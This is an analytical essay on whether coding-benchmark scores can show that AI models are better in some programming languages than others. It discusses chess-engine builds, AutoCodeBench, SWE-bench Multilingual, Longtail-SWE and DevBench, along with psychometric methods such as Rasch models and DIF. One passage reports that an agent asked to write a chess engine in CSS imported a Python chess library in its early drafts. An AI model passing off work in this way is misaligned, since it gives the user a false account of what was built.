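In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) chose chess engines, programs that play chess, as the common problem. Between February and April 2026, Acher asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build them in 17 languages, including Rust, Python, COBOL, the typesetting language LaTeX, and Brainfuck, a deliberately impractical language with only eight commands. Acher could report errors and ask for a stronger engine but suggested no chess techniques. The agents built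 at least one working engine in every language, and the main collection contains 29 engines.

Chess engines can be checked the same way in any language. One check counts the possible sequences of moves from a given position. From the start of a game there are 20 after White's first move, 400 after Black's reply and 8,902 after White's second move. An engine that gets these numbers wrong applies a rule incorrectly. To measure playing strength, Acher and Jézéquel had the engines play the same opponents under the same time limits and calculated Elo ratings. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about three games in four. Only engines in mainstream compiled languages, such as Rust and C++, reached 1900 to 2100. Engines in specialised, older or esoteric languages were hundreds or thousands of points weaker.

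The rating depends on both how well the agent wrote the engine and how fast the language runs. An engine chooses a move by trying moves and replies, and a typical position has about 35 legal moves. Even with the standard shortcut for skipping hopeless lines, searching one move further ahead multiplies the work by at least about √35, or 6. A program that runs 36 times slower therefore searches about two fewer moves ahead in the same time, and it will usually lose even if its author understood chess equally well. The counts of move sequences don't have this problem because a slow engine can still get them right.

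Acher and Jézéquel list six factors that they couldn't separate, including how well the model knows the language, the computer used and random differences between sessions. They decline to rank the languages by cause. Letting each engine examine the same number of positions, instead of giving each the same amount of time, would remove most of the effect of speed. Building several engines per language would show how much sessions differ by chance.

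A first version of an engine in a mainstream language typically needed a handful of prompts and $2 to $30 of computation, while the harder languages needed 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480. The sessions had no common budget and ended when progress stalled. With a limit of $30 each, some of the engines in harder languages might never have worked. The ratings alone do not show these differences in cost.

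It can be unclear which language an agent is working in. Early drafts of one engine that was supposed to use CSS, the language for styling web pages, imported a Python chess library to handle the chess. Acher and Jézéquel caught this by reading the code and searching it for such imports. The Brainfuck engines consist of about 5,000 to 10,000 lines of Python that generate 5.6 megabytes of Brainfuck. The final program is in Brainfuck, as requested, but most of what the agent wrote was Python.

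## Giving each language its own problems

A native benchmark, with problems written or collected separately for each language, can include work that exists in only one of its languages. Its C problems can come from the database Redis, where a fix may involve releasing memory by hand, and its PHP problems from the web framework Laravel. Such problems are much closer to what C and PHP programmers do at work than Multi-LCB's contest problems are.

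The drawback is a difficulty confound: a score gap between two languages may come from harder tasks, not from weaker ability.

### Elixir and Python in AutoCodeBench

AutoCodeBench, by Chou and colleagues, reports the share of problems in each of its 20 languages that at least one of more than 30 models solved. The share is 97.5% in Elixir, a fairly rare language used mainly for web and messaging servers, and 63.3% in Python. The models all failed on 5 of the 198 Elixir problems and 72 of the 196 Python problems.

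| | Elixir | C# | Python | Rust | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one model | 97.5% | 88.4% | 63.3% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 80.3% | 74.9% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small older model | 47.5% | 44.2% | 18.9% | 6.0% | 10.6% |

Elixir's design might explain this. In Python, `numbers.sort()` reorders the list in place and returns nothing, so a programmer who writes `numbers = numbers.sort()` loses the list. Elixir's `Enum.sort(numbers)` returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged, because data in Elixir never changes once created. A model writing Elixir doesn't have to keep track of which function might have altered a list, so there are fewer mistakes it can make.

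The other languages don't fit this explanation well. Racket, which encourages a similar style, has a high share of solved problems (88.3%), but so do C# and Kotlin (89.5%), where programs change data freely. R functions normally can't change their caller's data either, but R's share is only 74.2%.

### How the problems were made and filtered

An alternative explanation is that the Elixir problems are easier. For Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell, Chou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 turn code from public GitHub repositories into small self-contained programs and write test inputs for them. They ran each program to record the correct outputs, then had DeepSeek-V3 write the problem description. They had too little varied code for the other 14 languages, so they translated unused problems from the first six, using Python problems for Elixir.

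AutoCodeBench is only partly a native benchmark, because its Elixir problems started as Python programs. They probably rarely require what Elixir is known for, such as running thousands of small processes that restart after a crash. They aren't translations of the benchmark's own Python problems, though, so the two sets have no problems in common.

Chou and colleagues then removed problems that were too easy. They had a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times, and discarded those it solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

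The filter depends heavily on how reliable the weaker model is in each language. If the model has a 99% chance of solving an easy problem in Python, its chance of solving it ten times in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the problem will probably be removed. If its chance on an equally easy problem in Elixir is only 70%, because the model sometimes gets the syntax wrong, the chance of ten successes falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the problem almost certainly stays. Stronger models that write Elixir's syntax correctly then solve it without trouble.

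Chou and colleagues note that top models do much better in the less common languages, and think DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite probably failed to remove the simple problems there. In a sample of 3,600 problems from the six original languages, filtering out simple problems lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.4% to 31.6%. If the filter removed almost nothing in Elixir, that could account for roughly half of Claude Opus 4's 40-point gap between Elixir and Python.

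Weak filtering can't be the full explanation, though, because it should also have raised the scores in Rust, which is hard for small models. Chou and colleagues give the share of discarded problems only for Python. The same figures for Elixir and Rust would show how unevenly the filter worked.

Faulty problems probably lower the Python scores as well. The annotators judged 83.5% of the Python problems valid, the lowest figure among the six languages they checked. At that rate, about 32 of the 196 Python problems are faulty, which could explain many of the 72 that no model solved. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omitted the name of a function the tests call. The filter increased the share of faulty problems because it removed easy ones but kept those that required guessing a function's name, which no model can solve ten times out of ten. The annotators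 didn't check the Elixir problems, but models could hardly have solved 97.5% of them if a sixth had been impossible to solve.

Chou and colleagues also made a smaller version, AutoCodeBench-Lite, by dropping problems with fewer than two correct solutions, ranking the rest by how many models had solved them, and keeping the hardest. This removed 137 Elixir problems. No model had solved five of them, so nearly all the others must have been too easy. It also removed 131 Python problems, including 72 that no model had solved. On the Lite version, Claude Opus 4 scored 65.6% in Elixir and 56.9% in Python, a gap of about 9 points, compared with 40 on the full benchmark.

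Part of this change is automatic, because choosing problems by how many models solved them brings the two sets closer together even if Elixir really is easier for models to write. The Lite scores therefore don't show which explanation is right.

### Ability and difficulty in a single score

A simple model from educational testing, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows why. It gives the probability of solving a problem as

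1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the ability of the test-taker and d is the difficulty of the problem. Only the difference a − d matters. If every problem in a language had the same difficulty, Claude Opus 4's 80.3% in Elixir would mean a difference of 1.4, and its 40.3% in Python would mean −0.4.

Claude might have an ability of 1.0 in both languages, with a difficulty of −0.4 for the Elixir problems and 1.4 for the Python ones. Or the difficulty might be 1.0 in both languages, with an ability of 2.4 in Elixir and 0.6 in Python. Both accounts fit the scores equally well, and so does any mixture of the two. Adding more problems of the same kinds wouldn't show which is right, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between ability and difficulty in each language.

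Separating a model's ability in a language from the difficulty of that language's problems requires information beyond the scores, and shared problems are one way to get it. For example, someone could translate AutoCodeBench's 196 Python problems into Elixir and run the same models on both versions. If Claude still did 40 points better in Elixir, the language itself would be a much more plausible reason.

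A benchmark can also be too small to show a difference. By Chou and colleagues' count, McEval has 2,007 problems across 40 languages, or about 50 per language, which is as few as a single DevBench cell has.

### Bugs from real projects

In AutoCodeBench, language models wrote the problems. SWE-bench Multilingual, which Kabir developed in 2025 with the SWE-bench team, instead takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in popular GitHub projects. It has 300 tasks from 41 projects, including 42 tasks for C and C++ together and 43 for Rust.

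Kabir ran one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in an agent with a spending limit of $2.50 per task. It solved 43% of the tasks, against 63% on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 12 of the 42 C and C++ tasks (29%) and 25 of the 43 Rust tasks (58%). The 95% intervals are about 17% to 44% and 43% to 72%, respectively, using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than the one used for DevBench above. If the tasks were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

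But the tasks come in groups, one group per project:

| Rust project | Solved | C or C++ project | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nushell | 5 of 5 | json | 1 of 1 |
| bat | 6 of 8 | redis | 5 of 12 |
| axum | 4 of 7 | fmt | 3 of 11 |
| tokio | 5 of 9 | valkey | 1 of 4 |
| ripgrep | 1 of 2 | jq | 2 of 9 |
| coreutils | 2 of 5 | micropython | 0 of 5 |
| ruff | 2 of 7 | | |

Tasks from one project share its code, build system and style of testing, so an agent that does well on one is more likely to do well on the next. They may also require the same outside knowledge. For example, ruff is a Python linter written in Rust, so fixing it often requires knowing Python's rules too. Claude's Rust score would be 64% without the ruff tasks and 53% without those from nushell, a command shell.

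When outcomes within a group are correlated, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. With groups of m tasks and a correlation of ρ between two tasks in the same group, statisticians divide the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With about seven tasks per project, a correlation of 0.1 would make the divisor 1.6, so the 43 Rust tasks would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones. The margin of error would grow from about 15 points to 19. The real correlation is unknown. Across the whole benchmark, scores for projects in the same language vary only slightly more than they would by chance, but with so few tasks per project, a moderate correlation would be hard to detect.

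The choice of projects matters even if the correlation is small, because it determines what the "C/C++" score measures. Eleven of the 12 C++ tasks come from fmt, a text-formatting library. Of the 30 C tasks, 16 come from Redis and Valkey, which started in 2024 as a copy of Redis. The score mostly reflects work on a database and two smaller programs, jq and micropython, and has little to do with the games, browsers and trading systems that C++ programmers often work on.

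Kabir tried to find out whether some languages had harder tasks. Nobody had rated the tasks for difficulty, so he estimated it from the number of lines changed in the developers' fix. This didn't explain how the languages ranked, because Rust fixes were longer on average, yet Claude did best in Rust. He concluded that it is hard to tell which factors matter most. Length is also a weak measure of difficulty, since a memory error that takes one line to fix can take days to find.

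The selection may also have changed the tasks' difficulty more in some languages than in others. Kabir dropped about 30% of the candidate projects because he couldn't build them on his own machine or because the build or the tests took too long. Large C++ projects often build slowly, so this step could have removed more of the demanding work in C++ than in PHP, which needs no compiling. He doesn't break the 30% down by language. He also kept only issues with a clear description and tests that accept any valid solution, which favours small fixes, and the median fix changes 10 lines.

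### The same order in twelve set-ups

Newer benchmarks test more models, but the difficulty confound remains. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,963 tasks in eight languages. In each task, the model receives a bug report and must write tests that fail on the faulty program and pass once the developers' fix is in place. Kusama and colleagues ran 12 combinations of agent and model on 340 of the tasks, 40 or 45 per language.

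In all 12 combinations, the Python score was higher than the overall score, and the Go and C++ scores were lower. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, the best combination, succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks and 52.5% of the C++ tasks.

The agreement among all 12 combinations doesn't establish that models are better at Python, because they all attempted the same 40 Python tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every combination benefits, so the agreement shows only that the pattern doesn't depend on one model or agent. Kusama and colleagues point out that the C++ tasks come from the largest codebases, averaging 994,000 lines, and that the developers' own tests for them changed 294 lines on average, compared with 24 for Python. Codebase size doesn't explain the Go results, though, because Go projects average only 102,000 lines, compared with 704,000 for Python.

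The agent also changes the order of the other languages, as Claude Sonnet 5's success rates show:

| Agent | Python | Rust | TypeScript | Java | Go | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSWE-agent | 42.5% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 42.5% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| MOpenHands | 67.5% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Claude Code | 67.5% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 35.0% | 37.8% | 37.5% |

Java ties with Python for second place with MSWE-agent and comes last of all eight languages with the other two agents. TypeScript rises from 22.2% to 80.0% when the agent changes but the model and tasks stay the same, so someone who used only MSWE-agent would conclude that Claude Sonnet 5 is poor at TypeScript. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands generally does better because it can run any command and react to the result, while MSWE-agent has a more restricted set of commands.

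Some failures come from a particular project rather than from its language. Catch2, a C++ library for writing tests, has a check of its own that runs many tests and compares their combined output with a saved copy. An agent wrote four correct tests for a bug in Catch2, but adding them changed the combined output, so the check failed and the whole attempt counted as a failure. This lowers the C++ score, but the agent's mistake was that it didn't notice how Catch2 tests itself. A Python project with a similar check would have caused the same problem.

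The mix of task types can also differ between languages. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), software engineers wrote 284 tasks on 18 projects. Of these, 124 were questions about how a program works, 90 were requests for tests and 70 were requests to reorganise code without changing what it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in Google's own agent, succeeded on 16.0% of the questions and 33.8% of the reorganisations. If one language had four questions for every reorganisation and another had four reorganisations for every question, Gemini would score about 20% in the first and 30% in the second, even if it were equally good at both languages. The paper does report results by language, but with 18 projects, each language has only a few.

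### Thirteen less common languages

In languages with few users, benchmark makers have fewer bug reports to choose from, so how they select tasks matters even more. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) contains 202 tasks from 129 projects in 13 languages, including Elixir, Erlang, Haskell, R and Swift. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Pass@1, at 81.5%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 78.4%.

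Averaged over the nine models, Erlang had the highest score, at 73.5%, and Elixir was among the three lowest, at 50.4%. This is surprising given AutoCodeBench's results. It also casts doubt on the explanation based on Elixir's design, because Erlang and Elixir run on the same virtual machine and neither lets a program change existing data. If that restriction made code much easier for models to write, both languages should do well.

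It doesn't refute the explanation, because repairing a large project is different from writing a short function, and the samples are small. Opus solved all 12 Erlang tasks in each of its three attempts, but the 95% interval for 12 out of 12 is about 76% to 100%. It scored 75.4% on the 23 Elixir tasks, with an interval of roughly 55% to 88%. Dobrovolskii and colleagues warn that with 12 to 27 tasks per language, the differences in scores reflect these tasks and models, and don't show how difficult the languages are.

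Dobrovolskii and colleagues also applied the difficulty filter unevenly, and this time they say so. They removed every task that Qwen 3.8 27B solved in all three attempts, but put some back if a language would otherwise have had fewer than 15 tasks. Later checks removed more tasks. Elixir still has 23, so it can't have needed any easy ones to reach 15. Erlang, Haskell and R, the three languages with the highest scores, ended with 12, 14 and 14, so they may contain tasks that the filter would have removed in Elixir.

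R is probably a case where a small final number of tasks goes with a high score. In fresh attempts, Qwen 3.8 solved 69.0% of the R tasks, compared with 42.7% of all tasks. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Clojure has 13 tasks and the lowest average score of any language.

The number of tasks that reach the filter also depends on each language's build tools. Dobrovolskii and colleagues got 59 usable tasks in Elixir but only 6 in Kotlin and 2 in Scala when they used an existing method for installing projects and checking their tests. They then kept tasks whose descriptions or tests looked repairable, and had an agent fix broken tests while it installed each project. This raised the numbers to 109 in Elixir, 86 in Kotlin and 78 in Scala.

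For 63 tasks, the tests were repaired but the descriptions stayed the same, so Dobrovolskii and colleagues could grade the same Opus 5.5 answers with both versions of the tests. Of those answers, 29.1% passed the old tests and 67.2% passed the repaired ones.

One of these tasks shows how a language's conventions can make a test unfair. Erlang programs can store text as a list of characters or a block of bytes, while Elixir stores it as bytes. A user asked for an Erlang library to accept byte text as well as lists, to make it easier to use from Elixir. In all three attempts, Opus added this and left the handling of lists unchanged. The original tests also required the library to convert lists into bytes, which the request never mentioned, so all three answers failed. They passed the repaired tests.

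A native benchmark with unrepaired tests can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is. The size of the error could differ between languages, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues don't report it for each one. Defective tasks are also hard for people to identify. Two engineers independently checked 65 tasks from various stages of the process, and one marked 44 as defective and the other 41, but their agreement on individual tasks was barely better than chance (kappa 0.15).

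### One language, two sets of tasks

Researchers can separate the effect of a language from the effect of its tasks by testing a model on two sets of tasks in that language. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) does this while studying a setting in a tool that finds relevant code for a model. The tool gives the model 12 snippets from a project, and the model must fix a bug in a single reply. The setting limits the tool to one snippet per file, so the model sees a little of about 12 files instead of more of about five.

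On the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the setting off raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 39.2% to 46.8%. Adkins and Trapaidze then tested whether the gain would also appear in other languages. They used SWE-PolyBench, which has tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python and TypeScript, and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B. Before they had any results, they preregistered the method and the criterion for success. The main result would be the gain across both models and all four languages, and it had to be statistically significant.

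It wasn't. The overall gain was 2.6 points, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for each language were:

| Gain from switching the setting off | Java | JavaScript | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.7 | +8.1 | −1.3 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.0 | 0.0 |

Adkins and Trapaidze are most interested in comparing the two sets of Python tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 7.6 points on one and lost 1.3 on the other. They conclude that the effect depends on the pool of tasks, not on the language. If they had tested only SWE-PolyBench, they might have reported that the setting matters for JavaScript but not for Python.

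The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The Python result on SWE-PolyBench rests on 79 tasks, and the setting changed the outcome of only 13 of them, seven in one direction and six in the other. The 95% interval for the change of −1.3 runs from about −10 to +8, which just includes the gain of 7.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so chance could have produced the whole difference between the two Python results. The preregistered criterion also did not include the comparison of the two Python sets. The experiment measured the effect of a setting, so it gives only indirect evidence about how a model's overall score would change from one set of tasks to another.

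Adkins and Trapaidze's checks on the benchmark itself are more solid. Before grading any answers, they ran the developers' own fixes through SWE-PolyBench's tests. At first, only 267 of 303 fixes passed. One JavaScript project's passing tests didn't count because the grading software misread their output, a Python project needed files from a server that no longer existed, and some Java builds ran out of memory. After they repaired their own set-up, 280 passed, still below the 95% they had required in advance. They reported this shortfall and excluded the other 23.

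SWE-PolyBench's sample has 125 tasks per language, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results cover only the usable ones: 111 in JavaScript, 110 in Java, 79 in Python and 37 in TypeScript. The 37 remaining TypeScript tasks may differ in difficulty from the 88 that dropped out.

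## Which comparisons the scores support

The methods that testing specialists use to check whether exam scores are comparable across human languages also help to decide which conclusions a code benchmark's scores support. For example, the OECD gives PISA, its international test for school students, in more than 50 languages, and a French score can be compared with an Arabic one only if the two versions work the same way.

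### Exams in several human languages

The International Test Commission, an association of testing specialists, publishes standard advice on adapting tests, the *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Four of its 18 guidelines concern confirming that an adapted test works as intended. Specialists prefer "adapting" to "translating" because a faithful translation can still be harder than the original. *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments* (Badham, Oliveri and Sireci, 2025) gives an example from PISA's science questions. A question about the crescent moon may be harder in English because "crescent" is a less common word for English-speaking students than for French speakers, who know it from the pastry, or Arabic speakers, who know it from the symbol of Islam.

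An adapted test should have measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) repeats the formal definition that Meredith proposed in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the result, ξ is the ability that the test measures, g is the group the test-taker belongs to, and F is the probability distribution of results. The equation means that if one knows a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help to predict their result. For a code benchmark, the groups are the programming languages, and the same model takes the test once in each.

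A question that breaks this rule has differential item functioning, or DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning* that a difference in pass rates isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may have more of the ability. Suppose that models solve a certain problem 60% of the time in Python and 40% of the time in C++. If they do about 20 points worse on every C++ problem, this one isn't unusual. But if they do equally well in both languages on the other problems, it probably has DIF.

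Exam boards use anchor items, questions they believe to be equally hard in both versions of an exam, to place the two versions on one scale. Israel's university entrance test exists in Hebrew and five other languages. Its makers translate the mathematics questions, but they write vocabulary and analogy questions separately for each language because the languages differ too much for translation. They then link the scales through translated questions whose difficulties correlate at more than 0.80 between languages. Even so, Badham and colleagues describe a study of the verbal test in which linking across languages was about ten times less stable than linking two forms in the same language.

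The International Baccalaureate's literature exams are closer to DevBench. Each language has its own questions, written to common specifications, and examiners from different languages meet to align their marking. Specialists call this "parallel development", which is confusing because the equivalent code benchmark is called "native". This approach avoids translation errors, but there are fewer statistical ways to check whether the scores are comparable. DevBench has common specifications in its six categories but no anchor items.

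### Why the scores can't separate ability from difficulty

The Rasch model expresses the problem precisely if both ability and difficulty can depend on the language:

logit P = ability(model, language) − difficulty(item, language)

P is the probability that the model solves the item, and its logit is ln(P / (1 − P)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% about 1, and 27% about −1.

Now add a constant, c, to every model's ability in C++ and to the difficulty of every C++ problem:

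(ability + c) − (difficulty + c) = ability − difficulty

Every predicted probability stays the same, so C++ results cannot determine c, however many there are. The same is true of Java or any other language, each with its own constant. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) reports that, in a closely related model with at least three questions and very many test-takers, a shift like this is the only thing the data cannot determine. A quantity that doesn't depend on c can therefore be estimated from the scores.

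DevBench's results for two models illustrate this. If the problems within each language were all equally hard, GPT-5.5's 53.6% in Python and 38.3% in C++ would correspond to logits of 0.14 and −0.48. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 45.2% and 45.0% would both be about −0.2. Two accounts fit these four scores equally well:

| | C++ problems as hard as Python ones | C++ problems harder by 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's ability in C++, compared with Python | 0.62 lower | the same |
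| DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability in C++, compared with Python | about the same | 0.61 higher |

GPT-5.5 is weak at C++ in the left column, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is unusually good at it in the right column. In both columns, moving from Python to C++ favours DeepSeek V4 Pro over GPT-5.5 by about 0.61.

An anchor item would fix c, but only if it is equally hard in both languages. Wallin and Huang work through an example with five questions and two groups. Three of the questions are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If a researcher chooses the fifth question as the anchor, the analysis treats it as equally hard for both groups. The first three questions then appear 0.8 logits harder for the favored group, and that group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher than it is. The predicted answers do not change, so the researcher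 cannot detect the mistake from the data.

A researcher without a trusted anchor can instead assume that most questions are fair and choose the constant that minimizes the total size of the differences. This gives the right answer in the example because three of the five differences are zero. It fails when most questions shift together.

People who compare languages on a parallel benchmark assume that a shared problem is equally hard in every language and attribute the rest of the gap to the model. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model can express the same algorithm in Rust and in Python, but less so if the harness makes every Rust answer harder to write than it would be in ordinary work, for example because the input is awkward to handle.

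### Attempts to test AI benchmarks for invariance

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in AI benchmarks available in several human languages. They ran 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 multiple-choice questions in 7 languages. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages as anchors, and compared each language with English. Among the remaining questions, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. For these questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points on average.

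This is strong evidence that translating a question often changes its difficulty, at least for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the only ones Dhar and colleagues tested. Their method can't support their other conclusion, that the problem lies in specific questions and not in a language as a whole. If every Swahili question were harder by the same amount, the order of the questions wouldn't change, so the most stable questions would still serve as anchors and the analysis would record the extra difficulty as lower ability in Swahili. Badham and colleagues similarly object that DIF checks in exams can't rule out that every question is harder in one language.

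Total scores can be comparable across languages even when many questions show differential item functioning (DIF). Badham and colleagues cite a comparison of English and French mathematics questions in which 3 of 10 had DIF, but the differences largely cancelled out and the totals were comparable. This kind of analysis would suit MultiPL-E and Multi-LCB, where each problem exists in every language, but not DevBench, whose problems have no counterparts in other languages.

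An alternative is to link the difficulty scales through the models being tested. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides a large benchmark into subsets, runs the same models on all of them, and adjusts each subset's difficulty scale until the models' overall performance matches across subsets. This makes sense within one benchmark, since a model's ability doesn't change from one subset to the next.

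The same procedure can't show whether models are better at Python or C++, because matching their overall performance in the two languages assumes that the average model is equally good at both. It could still show which models do better in C++ than the others. Exam boards face the same difficulty when they link two language versions of an exam through bilingual students, because the method requires students who are about equally proficient in both languages.

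*Rating the Raters* (2026) shows how to work within this limit. It compares how people and language models rate hate speech on several questions, such as how respectful or insulting a comment is. The scales for people and models have unrelated zero points, so the paper shifts one scale until a single question has the same difficulty on both. It then compares the distances between questions, which don't depend on where either scale starts.

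None of these methods measures how much scores would differ between two sets of problems written DevBench's way in the same language. *Lost in Translation* (2026) recommends a check of this kind for bias scores in different human languages. DevBench's published data allow a rough version. Three models each wrote about 600 of its problems, so every language has roughly 100 from each model. One could compare GPT-5.5's scores on the Python problems written by GPT-4o and on those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 problems in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 points, so a second complete set of 300 Python problems would give a much better answer.

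### Four comparisons and what they need

DevBench's scores could support four types of claim, which need increasingly strong evidence:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B in one language | Enough problems, and problems and a harness that favour neither model |
| A's lead over B changes between two languages | The same in both languages, and about twice as many problems per language for the same precision |
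| One model is better at Python than at C++ | Evidence that the two sets of problems are equally hard, such as anchor items |
| A model has a certain ability averaged over languages | All of the above, and a reason for the weight of each language |

These are the three highest-ranked models in DevBench, with Pass@1 in each language:

| Language | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 minus DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
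|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 53.6% | 45.2% | +8.4 | 54.1% |
| JavaScript | 49.2% | 45.5% | +3.7 | 47.5% |
| TypeScript | 38.9% | 36.1% | +2.8 | 42.5% |
| Java | 47.2% | 44.5% | +2.7 | 47.8% |
| C++ | 38.3% | 45.0% | −6.7 | 41.5% |
| C# | 33.7% | 43.7% | −10.0 | 9.9% |

#### Two models in one language

Two models' Python scores can be compared directly because both models attempted the same problems. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.4 points in Python. If we treat each score as 300 single attempts and the two models' successes as unrelated, the 95% margin is about 8 points, so the lead is barely significant. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same problems five times each. In C++, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads by 6.7 points, slightly less than the 8-point margin, so that lead is suggestive but not firm.

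Within a single cell, such as C++ API Usage, one model's score has a margin of error of up to about 14 points. The gap between two models has a margin of error of up to 20 points, which is larger than most differences between good models.

The problems might also favour one of the models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a third of them, and newer models from the same companies might find their predecessors' problems easier. Kumarappan and colleagues tested for this with a regression that controlled for model, language, category and answer length, and found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage. They also ranked the nine models separately on each writer's problems, and the rankings correlated at 0.91 or more. This is good evidence against strong favouritism, but with a correlation of 0.91 among nine models, those with adjacent ranks, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek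 V4 Pro, could still swap places.

A gap between two models can also depend on the mix of abilities in a test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) checked a safety benchmark for questions that favour either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Among models with the same overall score, the two companies' models differed on 13 questions. Most of these differences disappeared when the paper matched models on a narrower score, such as one for a single type of harm. The overall score had combined abilities in which the companies' models had different strengths.

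DevBench's total in each language combines scores from different task categories. Across all six languages, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 51.4% to 32.4% in Syntax Completion but trails it by 37.6% to 55.5% in Code Purpose Understanding. Doubling the number of syntax problems in the Python benchmark would increase GPT-5.5's lead in Python.

#### How a gap changes between languages

From Python to C++, the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro changes by 15.1 points, from +8.4 to −6.7. Each gap has a margin of about 8 points. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. The constant for each language cancels out because it raises or lowers both models' scores equally, so C++ problems that were uniformly harder than the Python ones would not reverse the order of the two models.

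The table contains 540 such changes, though, because nine models form 36 pairs and six languages form 15. If none of them were real, about 27 would still exceed a 95% margin. If someone picks the most striking change from the table, it will probably shrink with new problems. The change described above is less suspect than one picked from all 540 because it compares the two models with the highest averages, but its two languages were still picked for their contrast.

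Percentage-point gaps can also exaggerate a change. GPT-5.5's lead over Qwen3.6-27B, the weakest of the nine models, falls from 31.2 points in Python to 24.2 in TypeScript, but on the logit scale it barely changes, from 1.39 to 1.31. Qwen scores only 14.7% in TypeScript, and a score near zero drops by fewer points for the same loss of ability. Researchers should compare gaps on the logit scale as well as in percentage points.

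Even logits don't account for differences in how well problems separate strong models from weak ones. Wallin and Huang show that when this separation can vary between groups, the scores don't determine where each group's ability scale starts or how far it is stretched. A model's lead may therefore shrink from one language to another only because the second set of problems separates models less well.

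GPT-5.5 leads Llama 4 Maverick by 18.3 points in JavaScript but by only 2.4 in C++. The lead probably doesn't shrink because the C++ problems separate models poorly, since the nine C++ scores range from 13.5% to 45.0%, at least as widely as the JavaScript scores. A difference in how widely two languages spread the scores also cannot change which of two models is ahead, so the reversal between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is among the firmest cross-language results in DevBench.

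The gap between the two models is still a result about these particular C++ problems. If many of them covered subjects that DeepSeek V4 Pro knows well, the gap would change even if the model had no general advantage in C++. Testing both models on a second set of C++ problems would show whether it has that advantage.

A change in the gap within a single category is much harder to establish, because it involves four cells of 50 instances and has a margin of error of up to 28 points.

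#### One model in two languages

GPT-5.5 scored 15.3 points lower in C++ than in Python, well outside the margin of about 8 points, so it would probably also score lower in C++ on new problems of the same kinds. This doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is worse at C++, because the constant for each language doesn't cancel when only one model is involved.

Even for someone who doesn't care why a model fails, DevBench's scores don't show how often it will fail in everyday use, because Kumarappan and colleagues favoured situations in which completion tools do badly. A C++ team using GPT-5.5 in an editor shouldn't expect it to succeed 38% of the time. The scores would give failure rates directly if the C++ and Python problems were fair samples of what programmers ask for in each language.

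DevBench could keep its separate problems and add some that exist in all six languages, as the entrance test in Israel does with its translated questions. If GPT-5.5 scored 5 points lower in C++ than in Python on the shared problems and 15 points lower on the separate ones, about 10 of the 15 points would come from the separate C++ problems being harder. This assumes that the shared problems are equally hard in both languages.

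Choosing those problems would involve a compromise. A problem about bank transfers translates easily, while one about C++ move semantics doesn't, so the anchors would mostly come from Code Purpose Understanding and barely test API Usage or Low Context. Badham and colleagues describe the same dilemma for exam makers, who had to choose between anchors that are free of DIF but cover the subject badly and anchors that cover it well but include some DIF.

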